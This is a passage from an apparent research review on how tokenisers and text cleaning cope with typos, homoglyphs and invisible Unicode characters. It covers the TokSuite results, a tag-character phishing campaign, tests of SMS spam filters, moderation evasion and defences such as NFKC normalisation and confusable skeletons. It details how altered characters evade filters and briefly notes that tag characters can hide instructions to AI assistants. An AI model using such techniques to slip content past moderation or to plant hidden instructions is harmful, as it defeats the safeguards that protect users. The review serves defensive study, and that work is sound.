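XGLM's result on Unicode styling is the clearest effect of a tokeniser in the study. Its normaliser uses NFKC, a Unicode rule that turns many styled letters into plain ones, so the model often receives the original question. The drawback is that the model then cannot tell the styled and plain versions apart. XGLM's good average also depends on this category. Without it, the average drop would be 0.23, worse than that of most of the other tokenisers.

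ByT5's average drop equals those of XGLM, Comma and BLOOM, which all use subwords, even though ByT5 works in bytes and cannot break a word into unfamiliar pieces. It did better on English spelling and grammar mistakes, with a drop of 0.04 against an average of 0.11.

TokenMonster had the smallest average drop, even though its 32,000 tokens come from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that it represents the same word more consistently than other tokenisers. TokenMonster's documentation describes two features that would have this effect. The tokeniser marks capitals with separate tokens, so "However" and "HOWEVER" can share the same token for the word, and it separates accents from their letters.

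Some of the detailed results fit this explanation. Capitalising the questions did not lower TokenMonster's accuracy, while the average drop across the models was 0.14. Typing Turkish on an English keyboard, which turns "ş" into "s", did not lower it either, while the average drop was 0.16. But consistency has not made TokenMonster the best model for reading altered text. Its accuracy on the original questions was the lowest of all, and multiplying that by the share it kept gives about 63% on altered text, close to Llama's 64%.

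Homoglyphs did little damage, with an average drop of 0.11. The drops ranged from 0.03 for XGLM and Phi-3 to 0.28 for Aya, but there were too few questions for the exact order to mean much.

An alteration can also cause errors without splitting a word into several tokens. When "week" became "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", six of the fourteen models got the answer wrong, although both words are single tokens.

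### Differences between languages

Noise reduced accuracy by 0.21 in the other languages, compared with 0.15 in English. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute the larger drop partly to how subword tokenisers break up damaged words. In one example, a misplaced space turns the Turkish "gün sayısı" ("day count") into "güns ayısı".

| Tokeniser | gün sayısı | güns ayısı |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | gün, sayısı | gün, s, ay, ısı |
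| Llama 3.2 | gün, sayısı | gü, ns, ay, ısı |
| ByT5 | 13 bytes | the same 13 bytes, with two in swapped positions |

The misplaced space turns two whole words into four fragments for mBERT and Llama. One fragment, "ay", is Turkish for "month", although the question is about days. GPT-2's tokeniser splits the phrase into seven pieces with or without the misplaced space. Even so, Turkish typos lowered the scores of all three subword models by about the same amount, 0.22 or 0.23, compared with 0.11 for ByT5.

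Fragmentation cannot fully explain the difference between languages, because ByT5 also lost more in the other languages (0.18) than in English (0.14). The models had seen far less text in each of those languages, which probably contributed.

The kinds of alteration also vary from language to language. The table gives the average drop over all fourteen models for some of them.

| Alteration | English | Italian | Turkish | Farsi | Chinese |
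|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong neighbouring key | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Typos | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 | – | – |
| Scanning errors | 0.16 | – | – | – | 0.24 |
| Missing spaces | 0.17 | – | – | – | 0.53 |
| Zero-width characters | – | – | – | 0.24 | −0.01 |

The 0.53 for missing spaces in Chinese comes from text in Pinyin, the Latin spelling of Chinese, which is already hard for the models even with spaces. This figure inflates the average for other languages, but a gap remains without it. Zero-width characters had almost no effect in Chinese but a considerable one in Farsi. Farsi spelling uses some of them to control how letters join, so a model can mistake a stray one for a real spelling difference.

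### The tokeniser compared with size and training

To test whether size matters, Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of three sizes with Llama's tokeniser.

| Parameters | Accuracy on original text | Average drop | English noise | Noise in other languages | Unicode styling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 78% | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 1 billion | 87% | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
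| 7 billion | 93% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

They conclude that robustness stays mostly the same across model sizes, except on noise. But noise covers most of the everyday flaws that readers overlook, and the largest model lost only about half as much on it as the smallest. Across the fourteen tokenisers at one billion parameters, the drop for English noise ranges from 0.10 to 0.19. A larger model therefore made at least as much difference to typos and similar errors as a different tokeniser did. Model size made no difference for styled characters, but XGLM's normaliser removed most of the loss.

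Results from industry models, which are often larger and were trained on far more text, support the same conclusion. The table compares these models' average drops with those of the TokSuite models that use the same tokenisers.

| Tokeniser | TokSuite model | Industry model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (8 billion parameters) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.26 | 0.17 (2 billion), 0.13 (9 billion) |
| Llama 3 | 0.26 | 0.21 (1 billion), 0.19 (8 billion) |

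Altıntaş and colleagues call these improvements modest, but for Qwen the difference of 0.15 is larger than the 0.10 gap between the best and worst tokenisers in TokSuite. The industry models differ from the TokSuite ones in too many ways to identify the cause, but a tokeniser evidently does not determine how much accuracy a model will lose. Styled characters were again the exception, with an average drop of 0.46 across twenty industry models.

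The results also depend partly on chance in training. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama model three times from different random starting values and got average drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. All the tokenisers except TokenMonster, thirteen of the fourteen, have average drops between 0.22 and 0.27, so retraining could change much of their ranking. In the study's significance tests, most of the differences were too large to be chance, but the tests compared single models and cannot show how much retraining would change the results.

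The models were also trained on different amounts of text, because a token covers more text in some vocabularies than in others. The same number of tokens came to 100 gigabytes for ByT5 and 477 for XGLM. To check whether this affected the results, Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on identical text.

| Tokeniser | Same number of tokens | Same text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
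| Gemma 2 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Comma | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

They take the small changes as evidence that the tokeniser determines robustness. Yet when the models are trained on identical text, the four tokenisers are almost equally robust, and Comma's earlier advantage disappears. ByT5, which was not among the four, would have needed about four and a half times as much training to read as much text as the Llama model, and nobody knows how robust it would then have been.

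### Base models and instruction tuning

All fourteen TokSuite models are base models. Zheng and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models handle unusual token splits far better than base models, so TokSuite might overstate the problem for chatbots.

The industry results only weakly support that. Instruction tuning reduced the average drop from 0.21 to 0.16 for the smallest Llama model and from 0.17 to 0.15 for the smallest Gemma. It made no difference to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the 3-billion-parameter one did slightly worse.

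The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. The base models that Zheng and colleagues studied went wrong mainly when writing, by imitating the apparent misspellings. TokSuite's models only rank answers already written, so they have little opportunity to imitate anything. TokSuite also changes the characters themselves, which can remove information that tuning cannot restore. Neither study tested how much the choice of tokeniser matters when a chatbot writes its own answer to altered text.

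### Changing one setting at a time

Real tokenisers differ in vocabulary size, algorithm, normalisation and training text all at once, so TokSuite cannot show which of these matters. Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant link between robustness and vocabulary size or the number of tokens per word. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title after examining 27 existing measures of tokenisers and two new ones.

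Training new tokenisers that differ in one setting avoids the problem. *TokEval* (2026) did this with 46 tokeniser configurations and models of 1.27 billion parameters. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared 25 pairs of tokenisers by how well models using them predicted text in 31 languages. Building the vocabulary from English alone harmed prediction the most. TokenMonster's vocabulary also comes from English alone, so a choice that harms the prediction of ordinary text can evidently accompany a small relative drop on altered text.

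The best evidence on how individual tokeniser settings affect the handling of typos comes from small models. In *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025) trained BERT models with 110 million parameters and varied the BPE vocabulary. They tested the models on sentiment, paraphrase and entailment, with and without simulated spelling errors.

| Vocabulary size | Score on original text | Score with typos | Relative drop |
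|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 0.09 |
| 4,000 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 0.13 |
| 32,000 | 81.7 | 68.4 | 0.16 |
| 64,000 | 81.2 | 68.3 | 0.16 |
| 128,000 | 81.4 | 67.4 | 0.17 |

The model with the smallest vocabulary had the best score on text with typos as well as the smallest drop, so its low starting score doesn't fully explain the small drop. Its tokens are mostly very short, which probably helps because a typo leaves more of them intact. But the same model did worst on the original text, and it scored 58.7 at telling English dialects apart, compared with 88.8 for the 32,000-token model.

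The text used to build the vocabulary hardly mattered. On text with typos, the model scored 68.7 with a tokeniser trained on Twitter posts and 68.3 with one trained on Wikipedia, although the Twitter tokeniser should have more tokens for common misspellings. All these models learned from the same mixed text, so having a token for a misspelling seems to be of little use by itself.

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) looked for the mechanism behind such differences. They measured how many tokens have to change to turn the original sequence into the altered one. With 10% of characters or words affected, replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. They also tested nine models that turn sentences into vectors for comparing meaning. The models' losses varied six times as much with altered characters as with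 missing words, and models that shared a tokeniser behaved more alike.

Tao and colleagues also gave four older models the same brief training in comparing sentences. With 10% of characters replaced at random, CANINE, which reads single characters, kept 70% of its original performance, while the three subword models kept 49% to 55%. When words were missing instead, all four kept 85% to 90%, so CANINE's advantage was specific to altered characters. But the four had first learned from text in different ways, so the tokeniser may not account for the whole difference. When a deleted word and an altered character changed equally many tokens, the deletion shifted the sentence's vector about three times as far, presumably because it also removed some of the meaning, so the number of changed tokens is not a complete explanation either.

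## Evidence from spam filters and other systems in use

Experiments cannot show whether people use altered text outside the laboratory, or whether finished products handle it better than models alone. A working filter may also check who sent a message and where its links lead, so it can block a message even when its tokeniser misreads the text.

### An invisible character in phishing email

In September 2026 Microsoft described a phishing campaign that offered business loans and lines of credit. The senders put an invisible Unicode tag character inside financial words, for example splitting "funding" into "fun" and "ding".

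Tag characters are an invisible copy of the ASCII set, originally meant for marking the language of a text. During 2025 they became well known among security researchers as a way to hide instructions to AI assistants. Microsoft's researchers were searching email for such instructions when they found the campaign. Their first search rule flagged every message with a tag character, including harmless ones, because the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales contain these characters. They then excluded the flags and counted the rest.

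| Date in 2026 | Messages with tag characters |
|---|---|
| 8 February | about 21,000 |
| 9 February | over 1.3 million |
| 26 February | 2.37 million, the peak |
| Late March | roughly 80% fewer per weekday than in the first phase |
| After 15 May | few, with occasional small spikes |

The jump was a real change, not just a weekend effect. The campaign almost stopped at weekends, and 8 February was a Sunday, but the counts had also been low on the weekdays before.

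These figures count messages that contained the characters, whether or not they reached anyone. Parts of Microsoft's protection that did not depend on detecting tag characters flagged over 99% of the messages. These parts included sender and link reputation checks and machine-learning spam classifiers. Microsoft gives only the combined figure, so the classifiers may have worked well on the altered words or contributed very little.

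The senders did not disguise the same kind of word in their own addresses as they did in the text. The twenty busiest sender domains on 9 February were combinations of just 28 words, among them "funding", "capital" and "loan".

Most of the messages went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing platform. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system gives the same verdict on a message with or without invisible characters. That suggests the system handles the characters correctly, but its verdicts could still be wrong, and the platform sent these messages in very large numbers.

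The campaign shows that attackers use the gap between what people read and what software receives, but not that they defeated a tokeniser. Microsoft says only that the inserted character may change the tokens, and a filter that searches for the exact string "funding" would miss the altered word without using a tokeniser. The wider campaign did not depend on tag characters, since it began before the senders adopted them and continued after they dropped them. Tag characters can also help a filter, because they are rare in ordinary email and their presence is therefore a strong warning sign.

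### Spam filters for text messages

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman and three colleagues directly tested three phone apps, three online services and a set of open models. They downloaded 33 models, got 11 to run, and then tested how the seven most accurate handled altered text.

They first checked which alterations survive delivery by sending ten messages of each kind to an Android phone and an iPhone, over both SMS and its internet-based successor, RCS. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact, but reordered text did not because the sending app corrupted the control character that reverses the display. All the messages came from one SIM card in one country, so other networks may treat them differently. The card was new, so the sender's history could not influence the filters.

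Many of the systems performed poorly even on unaltered messages.

| System | Spam missed | Legitimate messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mezo (app) | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| SMS Shield (app) | 27.4% | 7.9% |
| VeroSMS (app) | 23.7% | 13.0% |
| Spam Hunter (service) | 85.4% | 7.9% |
| OOPSpam (service) | 68.8% | 0.5% |
| Plino (service) | 16.6% | 65.0% |
| Best open model | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The three services were built for email or general text, which may explain their results. Salman and colleagues report no results for them on altered messages. If a service already misses 85% of ordinary spam, altering the messages can lower its detection rate by at most 15 percentage points.

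For the other systems, the researchers altered about 300 spam messages. The visible alterations changed at most one character per word, and only in words common in spam. The researchers left links and phone numbers unchanged. The table shows the share of this spam that each app still caught.

| Alteration | Mezo | SMS Shield | VeroSMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 78.5% | 79.3% |
| Similar-looking digit or symbol | 66.2% | 69.8% | 70.4% |
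| Neighbouring letters swapped | 64.7% | 63.2% | 69.7% |
| Letter added | 62.7% | 66.7% | 68.4% |
| Letter deleted | 59.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Space inside a word | 47.3% | 51.4% | 54.8% |
| Invisible characters | 42.6% | 45.2% | 46.3% |
| Homoglyphs | 41.2% | 42.7% | 40.4% |

With about 300 messages, chance can shift each figure by up to 6 points, but most of the falls are far larger. An ordinary space inside a word did nearly as much harm as an invisible character. The harm therefore seems to come from breaking up the word, though an invisible character has the advantage that the recipient doesn't notice it.

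The apps are closed products, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the loss comes from a tokeniser. The apps also caught only 32% to 37% of reordered spam, which is puzzling because the delivery check had found that such messages cannot arrive intact. Presumably the apps received damaged text, in which case these figures don't measure how well they detect intact reordered spam.

### Whether text cleaning explains the differences between models

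The open models are easier to interpret because their design is public. The table gives the share of spam each filter caught, and most of the filters' names include the model they were built on. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

| Model | Unaltered | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| maria_distilbert | 97.7% | 91.3% | 31.9% |
| ngadou_bert | 94.1% | 90.6% | 67.9% |
| satish860_sms | 96.4% | 88.3% | 36.0% |
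| sureshs_distilbert | 92.9% | 80.6% | 27.6% |
| wesley_bert | 85.2% | 65.6% | 33.2% |
| mrm8488_bert | 78.3% | 55.6% | 70.9% |
| maria_roberta | 99.7% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

Text cleaning seems to explain the difference between the first and last rows. BERT's normaliser deletes format characters, and Hugging Face's *Normalizers* lists this step as on by default. RoBERTa uses a byte-level tokeniser like GPT-2's, which keeps them. The DistilBERT model would therefore receive the original words, while the RoBERTa model would receive words broken up by format characters.

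Homoglyphs provide a further check because the cleaning step does not correct them. A model protected by cleaning should do much worse with homoglyphs than with invisible characters. Five of the seven models did, by 23 to 59 points. The RoBERTa model scored the same on both, as one would expect if neither had been removed.

But cleaning cannot be the whole explanation. All the BERT models lost something, and two lost 20 and 23 points. They would have lost nothing if cleaning had removed every invisible character, because they would have received the original text. The models' creators may have saved different tokeniser settings, or the normaliser may have kept some of the inserted characters. The source code in docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2* shows that the normaliser also turns unusual kinds of space into ordinary ones, which would split a word in two. Comparing the tokens of the original and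 altered messages would show which of these happened, but Salman and colleagues report only the models' classifications.

BERT's tokeniser is a likely cause of the large losses with homoglyphs. Hugging Face's version replaces a whole word with a single "unknown" token if any part of the word is missing from the vocabulary, so one rare look-alike character can erase a keyword. If the vocabulary contains the look-alike, the tokeniser only splits the word into fragments.

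The fall in the RoBERTa model's score may be exaggerated. The model caught 99.7% of the unaltered spam in this test but only 68.2% of the 5,000 spam messages from which the researchers say they randomly drew the sample. That difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. If 68.2% is the better starting point, invisible characters lowered the score by about 51 points instead of 82.

Software without a subword tokeniser can fail just as badly. Salman and colleagues also trained three simple filters that use only the words in a message. These caught 62% to 77% of unaltered spam but only 7% to 13% of spam with invisible characters. Each filter scored exactly the same with homoglyphs, presumably because either change turns a keyword into one that is missing from the filter's word list.

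### Defences for the filters

Salman and colleagues also trained their own small BERT filter, then trained two further versions on altered spam. The first was trained on every kind of alteration, and the second only on added letters and invisible characters, to test whether the training would help with kinds it had not included.

| Alteration in the test | No altered spam in training | Added letters and invisible characters only | Every kind |
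|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Space inside a word | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Invisible characters | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

The researchers conclude that the benefit carries over almost completely to similar alterations but leaves a large gap for homoglyphs. The evidence for the first claim is weak, because the original filter already caught 94% to 97% of spam with visible changes and had little room to improve. The homoglyph result is more encouraging than they suggest. Training on a limited set of alterations that included no homoglyphs still raised the homoglyph score by 38 points, about two thirds of the gain from training on every kind.

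The 99.5% in the last column may be too high. The paper says in one place that the messages altered for training came from the training set, and in another that they came from the test set. If they came from the test set, the filter was trained on some of the material it was tested on.

All the altered messages, in training and in testing, were spam, so a filter could do well simply by treating odd spelling as a sign of spam. One open model, mrm8488_bert, seems to do this, since it caught 78.3% of unaltered spam but 89.0% of spam with added letters. Such a filter might also block a friend's badly typed message, and the tests would not detect this.

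The other defence was to combine several filters, since one may catch a disguised message that another misses. The best results came from flagging a message whenever at least one filter did. Adding a filter under this rule can only increase both the amount of spam caught and the number of legitimate messages flagged. The last column, calculated from the published error rates, shows what share of flagged messages would be spam if spam made up 5% of all messages.

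| Filter | Spam caught with invisible characters | Spam caught with homoglyphs | Legitimate messages flagged | Flagged messages that are spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on every kind | 94.6% | 99.5% | 0.82% | 86% |
| Best three open models | 93.9% | 45.2% | 0.82% | 86% |
| All seven open models | 99.7% | 83.4% | 13.90% | 27% |
| Hybrid of three filters | 98.7% | 88.6% | 2.94% | 64% |

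The hybrid combined the partly trained BERT with two filters of other designs. It scored 88.6% on homoglyphs in the paper's table, though the text also gives 91.4%. Of 10,000 ordinary messages, 500 of them spam, it would catch about 497 of the spam messages and wrongly flag about 279 legitimate ones. Requiring a majority of its filters to agree would reduce the false alarms, but under that rule the hybrid caught only 48.6% of the spam with homoglyphs.

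Combining filters helped most against a kind of alteration that was missing from the training data. The single BERT trained on every kind of alteration caught more homoglyph spam than the hybrid and raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers combined seven of their own filters, the published false-alarm rate was 11.36%, but the rates for the separate filters add up to only 6.38%. A combination that flags a message whenever any one filter does cannot have a rate higher than that sum, so either a figure is wrong or the combination used different versions of the filters.

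### Respellings that people write themselves

Salman and colleagues generated their altered spam with programs, whereas Le, Ye and colleagues (2023) collected spellings that people had written. Their database, described in *CRYPTEXT*, contains over two million spellings, mostly from collections of abusive posts and rumours, grouped under about 400,000 sounds. It includes "suic1de", "vac-cine", "repubLIEcans" and words with repeated letters. It also includes correctly spelled words, and grouping by sound puts "thee" with "the", so the total is larger than the number of deliberate respellings.

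Some of these spellings add meaning. The capitals in "democRATs" make the word an insult, and a tokeniser that converts text to lowercase, as BERT's does by default, removes that meaning. Among tweets from November 2021, 46% of those found by searching for "vaccine" were negative, compared with 61% when the search included respellings of the word. Restoring the standard spelling would help a filter recognise the topic but could hide the writer's attitude.

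Le and colleagues then put such spellings into other texts at random. When they altered a quarter of the text, the accuracy of Perspective, Google's detector of toxic comments, fell by nearly 10%. Real writers choose which words to respell, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

Newer data suggest that look-alike and sound-alike spellings are a small part of evasive language, at least in the communities studied. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 620,045 posts about romance games and other games on Reddit and the Chinese social network Weibo. They used a language model to find toxic posts about the romance games and the words that made them toxic, then sorted the distinct words by how people had varied them.

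| Variation | Weibo (Chinese) | Reddit (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Slang and memes | 26.49% | 16.17% |
| Abbreviations | 6.58% | 5.11% |
| Similar sound, similar shape or symbol | 5.03% | 0.33% |
| Emoji | 1.79% | 1.16% |
| Any of these | 39.89% | 22.77% |

The third row includes 辣鸡, literally "spicy chicken", which sounds like the Chinese for "rubbish". That row accounts for about 200 of the 4,013 Chinese words but only two of the 606 English ones. The figures are lower limits, because they leave out posts that the detector missed. The lists also include ordinary words such as "spending" and "bugs", which lowers the percentages further. Even so, slang and abbreviations were far more common than substitutions, and correcting characters would not help a filter recognise an insult that is new to it.

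Korean offers more ways to disguise a word, because its letters combine into syllable blocks that people can alter by sound or shape. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) derived rules from the disguises used in posts on sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com. They then applied two to four kinds of change to each sentence in a collection of toxic and neutral texts. A multilingual classifier trained on the unaltered sentences scored 95.1 on unaltered text but 53.7 on the altered versions, little better than guessing. Training on altered sentences raised the score on altered text to 89.6. Because the researchers chose how many kinds of change to combine, these results do not show how well the classifier would do on typical posts.

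Other languages and settings may differ. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) studied about two million chat messages from the game platform. They found players respelling words, using digits for letters and spreading a message over several lines. Spreading a message over several lines was the most common method in the cases they reviewed.

A writer can disguise a word only so far before people can't read it either. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) reports this trade-off for seven language models, which both detected and understood less as the disguise grew stronger. The experiment had no human readers, who may understand disguises that the models don't. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberately disguised harmful text and found that people recognised over 86% of the harmful content, while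 thirteen moderation systems each detected under 1%. Those disguises also used emphasis and the arrangement of text on the page, so a better tokeniser alone would probably not close the gap.

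## Tests of cleaning text before it is tokenised

A program can try to undo alterations before the tokeniser receives the text. The aim of canonicalisation is to map all strings that people read alike to one form, but no existing method achieves this. The weaker methods leave many alterations in place, and the stronger ones also erase differences that readers need.

### Unicode normalisation

Normalisation, the mildest method, rewrites text by fixed rules so that equivalent encodings become one. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent strings should always look the same. For example, "á" can be encoded as one code point or as a plain "a" with a separate accent. This sense of "canonical" is unrelated to canonical tokenisation. Compatibility equivalence also covers variants that can look different, such as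 full-width letters, superscripts and joined letters like "ﬁ". The four normalisation forms differ in which equivalences they merge and how they store accents.

| What the form merges | Accents stored separately | Accents combined with letters |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical equivalents only | NFD | NFC |
| Canonical and compatibility equivalents | NFKD | NFKC |

A program produces any of them by splitting each character into its parts and sorting the accents into a fixed order. For NFC and NFKC, it then recombines the parts. Another rule, NFKC_Casefold, also converts capitals to lowercase and deletes characters that are normally invisible. The table shows what three of these methods do to six versions of "Bank".

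| Input | NFC | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bánk, with a separate accent | Bánk, with "á" as one code point | same as NFC | bánk |
| Ｂａｎｋ, full-width | no change | Bank | bank |
| 𝐁𝐚𝐧𝐤, mathematical bold | no change | Bank | bank |
| Bank, with a zero-width space | no change | no change | bank |
| Bаnk, with Cyrillic "а" | no change | no change | bаnk, still with Cyrillic "а" |
| Bnak | no change | no change | bnak |

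NFKC thus turns styled letters into plain ones, which explains XGLM's small losses on styled text, but it does not change the Cyrillic letter. *Stringalign* (2026), which describes a tool for checking automatic transcriptions, notes that no normalisation form gives such look-alikes the same code point. Normalisation does not correct typos either, since none of the four forms changes ASCII-only text.

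Two details can make normalisation fail in practice. Python's standard library has no function for NFKC_Casefold, and a common substitute, which applies NFKC and then converts capitals to lower case, leaves in invisible characters that NFKC_Casefold would remove. Joining two normalised strings can also produce one that is not normalised. For example, "a" and a separate acute accent are each in NFC, but when joined they should become "á". A program therefore has to normalise the assembled prompt, not just its parts.

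NFKC also changes meaning by removing formatting that readers may need in mathematics and recipes. It turns "2⁵ = 32" into "25 = 32" and "5¼" into "51⁄4". The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* recommends NFC for general text and NFKC mainly for identifiers, such as user names.

### Removing invisible characters

Microsoft advises email filters to delete tag characters and other invisible code points before they search for keywords. This turns "fun[tag]ding" back into "funding". Boucher and colleagues expect removal to stop attacks with invisible characters in many applications. For applications that need these characters, they suggest giving the characters their own tokens so that the tokeniser does not replace them with "unknown".

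Cleaning methods differ in which characters they delete. BERT's normaliser deletes Unicode's format characters, whereas NFKC_Casefold deletes those that Unicode marks as ignorable in display. Both delete zero-width spaces and tag characters. NFKC_Casefold also deletes the Hangul filler, a blank that Unicode classifies as a letter and that BERT's normaliser keeps. It does not delete a few visible Arabic signs that BERT's normaliser removes.

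Deleting control characters does not undo reordering or hidden deletions. In the earlier example of a payment to account 1234, the stored digits were 4321, and they stay in that order if a program deletes only the direction controls. The program first has to put the characters in the order they appear on screen. For each backspace, it has to delete the preceding letter as well as the backspace itself.

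Many invisible characters are part of normal writing. In the table, the Persian and Sinhala examples come from the Unicode Consortium.

| Original | Invisible character | Result of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Persian نامه‌ای, "a letter" | zero-width non-joiner | نامهای, "names of" |
| "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala | zero-width joiner | a form of "Sri" that readers would not accept |
| Emoji of a woman using a laptop | zero-width joiner | two emojis, a woman and a laptop |
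| Flag of Wales | tag characters spelling "gbwls" | a plain black flag |

Removing invisible tag characters turns the flag emoji of England and Scotland into the same black flag. In Persian, stray zero-width characters lowered the TokSuite models' accuracy, but deleting every zero-width character would change some words into others.

A program can instead check the surrounding characters. For identifiers, the Unicode Consortium proposes allowing a zero-width non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in the Persian example, and in certain consonant clusters of Indic scripts. Under this rule, a program would delete the character from "bank", because Latin letters don't connect, and keep it in the Persian word. The rule works less well for Tamil, which needs a joining character in only one case, so most of the Tamil sequences it allows look the same with and without the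 character.

### Skeletons for look-alikes

None of these methods changes a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (version 18, August 2026), better known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, provides a way to detect such substitutions. It defines a "skeleton" for every string, and two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are identical. The calculation uses a published list that gives many characters a prototype, a standard look-alike of one or more characters. Here is the calculation for "café" written with a Cyrillic "а" and a zero-width space.

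| Step | Characters |
|---|---|
| Input | c, Cyrillic а, zero-width space, f, é |
| 1. Convert to NFD | c, Cyrillic а, zero-width space, f, e, accent |
| 2. Delete ignorable characters | c, Cyrillic а, f, e, accent |
| 3. Replace each character with its prototype | c, Latin a, f, e, accent |
| 4. Convert to NFD again | no further change |

If the text mixes writing directions, the program first arranges it in display order. The result above keeps the accent, so it equals the skeleton of an ordinary "café" but not that of "cafe".

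Skeletons also match "paypal" with a version containing Cyrillic letters, and "scope" with "ѕсоре", which is entirely Cyrillic. They would have detected the spelling fraudsters used in 2000, which ended "paypal" with a capital "I", since "I" and "l" share a prototype.

The same list merges legitimate words. The prototype of "m" is "rn", so "modem" and "modern" both become "rnodern". The Russian word "сор" ("litter") has the same skeleton as the English "cop". The prototypes also make similarity all-or-nothing. If A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, even if a reader would never mix up A and C. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that the test is sometimes too inclusive, but considers that a graded measure of similarity would take much more computation.

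Skeletons are therefore unsuitable as input for a language model, which would receive "rnodern" instead of "modern". The Consortium says that skeletons are not for display and can change between versions of Unicode. It likens them to hash codes, short values that programs use to compare data. A filter could compare the skeletons of incoming words with those of "paypal" and "funding", and leave the words themselves unchanged.

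Combining skeletons with NFKC can cause further errors. The blogger paultendo, in *confusable detection without nfkc*, reports 31 characters for which the two methods disagree. One is the long "ſ" of old books, which NFKC turns into "s" and the list of prototypes turns into "f", so "ſale" becomes "sale" if a program applies NFKC first and "fale" if it calculates only the skeleton. According to paultendo, most software that checks for look-alikes does not apply NFKC first.

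### How much cleaning helps a detector

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how cleaning affects a detector of machine-written text. The cleaning program replaces look-alikes from a hand-picked list rather than using full skeletons, and turns curly quotation marks and similar symbols into plain ones. It then applies NFKD, deletes accents, recombines the remaining characters, removes format characters and collapses repeated spaces.

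The researchers used RAID, a benchmark that includes twelve kinds of altered text. They compared cleaning only the training texts, only the texts the detector had to classify, both, and neither. The table shows the share of machine-written texts the detector found when it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts.

| Training texts | Texts to classify | Found, unaltered texts | Found, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
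| Cleaned | Raw | 95.28% | 79.48% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 95.44% | 94.52% |
| Raw | Raw | 97.17% | 93.78% |
| Raw | Cleaned | 96.98% | 96.57% |

Almost all the benefit came from two kinds of alteration.

| Training texts | Texts to classify | Found, homoglyphs | Found, zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Raw | 11.05% | 1.12% |
| Raw | Raw | 85.78% | 73.80% |
| Raw | Cleaned | 96.98% | 96.98% |

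The last row equals the result for unaltered texts because cleaning turned the altered texts back into the originals. Mady and colleagues describe a rise from 11.05% and 1.12% to 96.98%, but this compares two detectors trained differently. For the detector trained on raw texts, cleaning added 11 points for homoglyphs and 23 for zero-width spaces. The detector trained on cleaned texts must have gained far more, since its training data contained no such characters.

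Cleaning made little difference to the other ten kinds of alteration, such as paraphrases. It lowered the last detector's score on unaltered RAID texts by 0.2 points and had no measurable effect on two collections without altered characters. For English, at least, this kind of cleaning seems to do almost no harm.

The evidence against cleaning the training texts is weaker. Cleaning made many altered texts identical to their originals, and the researchers then removed the duplicates. This left only 1,223 texts in a sample of 1,892 from RAID and removed much of the altered text that the detector would have trained on. Mady and colleagues therefore recommend cleaning only the texts to be classified. Training on raw texts matters greatly if the texts to be classified are not cleaned. If they are cleaned, it added only 2 points, or 7 in a second version of the detector. Three training runs of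 one configuration differed by up to 10.68 points, so even the larger gain could be chance. The benefit of cleaning at classification is more certain, because each comparison uses the same trained detector.

The researchers always applied the whole program, so the contribution of each step is unknown. The program's list of look-alikes evidently covers those in RAID but would miss many of the thousands in the LEGIT dataset. The program would also do more harm outside English. Deleting accents turns Turkish "ş" into "s", a change that by itself lowered the TokSuite models' accuracy.

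### Correcting spelling

Correcting typos requires knowledge of words. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a small word-recognition model in front of a BERT classifier of film reviews. The recogniser received each word's first letter, its last letter and the letters between them without their order, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" gave it the same input. The recogniser also used the surrounding words, which helps when a letter is missing or wrong.

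The researchers then tried every permitted change to the inner letters of a review's longer words, looking for one that made the classifier fail. When two changes were allowed, they kept the most damaging single change and searched for a second.

| System | No changes | One character changed | Two characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| With an existing spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
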